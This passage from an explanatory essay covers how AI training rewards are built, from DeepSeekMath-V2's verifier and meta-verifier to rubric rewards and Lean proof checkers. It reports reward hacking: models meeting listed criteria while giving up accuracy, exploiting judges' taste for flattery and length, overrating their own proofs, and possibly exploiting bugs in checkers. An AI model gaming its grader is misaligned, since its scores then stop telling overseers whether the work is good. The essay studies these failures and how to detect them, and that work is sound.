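3. Experts graded some of the critiques. Those grades trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults in a critique exist and justify the score.
4. They trained the verifier further, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's grade.
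5. The verifier's scores then became the reward for a model that writes proofs.

Without the meta-verifier, a verifier that gave a bad proof 0 for an invented reason would earn full marks, because only its score would be checked. Some of Weber's undergraduates made a similar mistake when they rejected a flawed proof for a bad reason. With the meta-verifier, the average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier gave those grades itself, so the rise partly reflects how well the verifier learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier grades highly.

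The proof-writing model also had to grade its own work, and 24% of its reward depended on how well it did so. For a proof that deserved 0, it earned nothing if it rated the proof complete, but 0.24 if it correctly reported the fatal flaw. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earned 1. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them.

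As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find, and Shao, Luo and colleagues automated the labelling too. The verifier analyses each new proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it repeatedly, and most of those checks must confirm the fault. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the same lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault is confirmed, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labellers completely.

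Repeating the analysis is a good way to catch oversights. If each analysis has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it 96% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a type of flaw that the verifier can't detect at all, perhaps because the experts who scored the first proofs also overlooked it. Shao, Luo and colleagues write that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they don't report the agreement rate or how often the original experts agreed with one another.

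Better evidence comes from mathematical experts who graded the finished model's best proofs. They judged five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fully solved, and gave the model 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90. Proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. If training had mainly taught the model to exploit its verifier, the experts would have rejected many of these proofs. However, the test covers a few dozen competition problems, and research proofs may contain kinds of error that never occur in such competitions.

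Another comparison in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is much weaker evidence because the judge was the same verifier used to train the model. The model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 in-house problems. But a model that has learned to write in the style its grader rewards will score higher with that grader than an equally good model trained without it. Models acting as judges can also overrate their own work, as o4-mini seems to have done in the Open Proof Corpus.

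The grading instructions require a proof that cites a published result to also prove that result to get full marks. This stops a model from filling a gap with an invented "well-known result", which human labellers may accept. Outside competitions, however, mathematicians build on published theorems all the time, so a verifier trained on this rule would mark down most sound research papers.

### Rubrics as rewards

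In medicine or law, a good answer often has no single standard of correctness, so developers turn to rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from a reference answer. It sorts the criteria into essential facts, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls, so the expertise comes from whoever wrote the reference answer. The usual reward, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives it, is the weighted share of criteria that an AI judge considers met:

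R = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

A response that meets criteria worth 5 and 1 points but misses one worth 3 scores 6/9, or 0.67. A partly correct answer therefore gets partial credit, whereas comparing it with an answer key would give it none.

Gains in recent experiments are modest. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on prompts with about seven expert-curated yes/no criteria each. The model's average rubric score on 81 prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This probably overstates the improvement slightly, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten versions of the model. The AI judge cost about $12 for the whole run, so applying the criteria costs very little once experts have written them.

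Adding up points also loses information, since two responses can earn the same total by meeting different criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. Across four sets of rubrics, mostly in medicine and science, the average score with this method was 1.7 points higher than with a standard training method. GLAD treats items to be labelled in a similar way.

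Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer. It also cites a study in which answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

It isn't clear how much is lost when a model writes the rubric. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, used 200 examples to compare rubrics from three models with versions that people had revised. The scores followed similar patterns, but the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter. The reviewers had mostly tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague. Having people revise rubrics that models draft is useful for training, because a lenient criterion rewards bad answers every time it applies.

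### Students that learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning with a rubric rewards a model for its score, even if the score doesn't reflect what the rubric's writer intended. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problems this causes to two sources. The first is the AI judge, which sometimes marks a criterion as met when stronger judges mark it as unmet. A better judge can largely fix this. The second is the rubric itself, which may leave things out. In one comparison, strong judges given the rubric chose the trained model's responses over those from before training, while judges of the same class without the rubric chose the earlier responses.

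The student met the listed criteria but sacrificed unlisted qualities such as factual precision, relevance and brevity. The equivalent for a proof would be a solution that contains every lemma on the marking scheme but connects them with a false argument. Stronger judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Students also learn to exploit the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that these include favoring flattery, self-praise and longer responses. The paper introduces a test bed in which researchers can give a judge a known bias and check whether the student learns to exploit it. Real biases are harder to spot because nobody knows in advance what to look for.

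A second judge can help find flaws that the training judge misses. *Rubric Dropout* grades the student model's responses every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other's fall, the student is learning to score well with the training judge without giving better answers. Using a different family reduces the risk that both judges favour the same style. It doesn't help with falsehoods that most models mark as correct, so a developer still needs experts to check a sample for those. This takes far fewer expert hours than labelling the training data would.

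### Proof checkers

When a model writes a proof in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks it, and flattery can't change the result. In training, that result can serve as the reward, with no need for a human label or a judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues mention two systems that specialise in formal proof. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at the Olympiad a year later.

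Until recently, translating mathematics into formal proof languages was too slow to supply many labels. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI agents produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

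Automatic checks can label work that would take a person years to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long. A person reading one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to finish it. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

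The certificate covers four points: the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Computers settled the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the theorem with the official statement, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that adds the conclusion as an extra assumption.

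Lean's kernel can have bugs, and a model trained against it might exploit one instead of finding a proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI tools exposed a burst of bugs in the kernel and other checkers during 2026. Programmers responded by writing more checkers, reasoning that independent programs seldom share a bug. Breitner built one that comes with a formal proof of its own soundness. That checker was among those that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, which is reassuring, but heavy training on the kernel's verdicts would make such attempts more likely.

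### Checking what the theorem says

No checker can determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

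A false statement does limited harm in training, since it has no valid proof and the model only wastes its attempts. A statement that is too weak does more harm, because a model can be rewarded for proving something trivial. For example, if a translator accidentally writes conditions that no number can meet, the theorem holds trivially and a model earns full reward for a one-line proof. If AI models also translate the problems, these mistakes enter the training data as a wrong answer key would.

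Formal code can also prove a narrower result than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. The code for one paper, on a problem open since 1960, proves a corollary instead of the main result. A developer who labelled a paper "verified" whenever its code compiled would mislabel about 13% of the 290.

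People therefore still have to read the statement, but this can be a small job. For the Riemann hypothesis, most of the checking was done in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Because this statement already existed, nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

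In other fields, the statement is itself long and technical. To state the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom Math's code needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the list's 26 exceptional cases, and considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This argument is sensible here because a mistake in a definition would probably make the list wrong and the theorem impossible to prove. The Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, has no proof, so this evidence is unavailable, and a proposed formal statement of it relies on more than 10,000 lines of code. Few people know both Lean and the geometry well enough to check them.

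Formal checkers can verify much less outside mathematics and parts of computer science. They can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what users need. They can't confirm that an experiment supports a claim about a drug, because logic alone can't settle that. Labels for such questions still come from experts, from rubrics and answers they wrote, or from models that learned from them.
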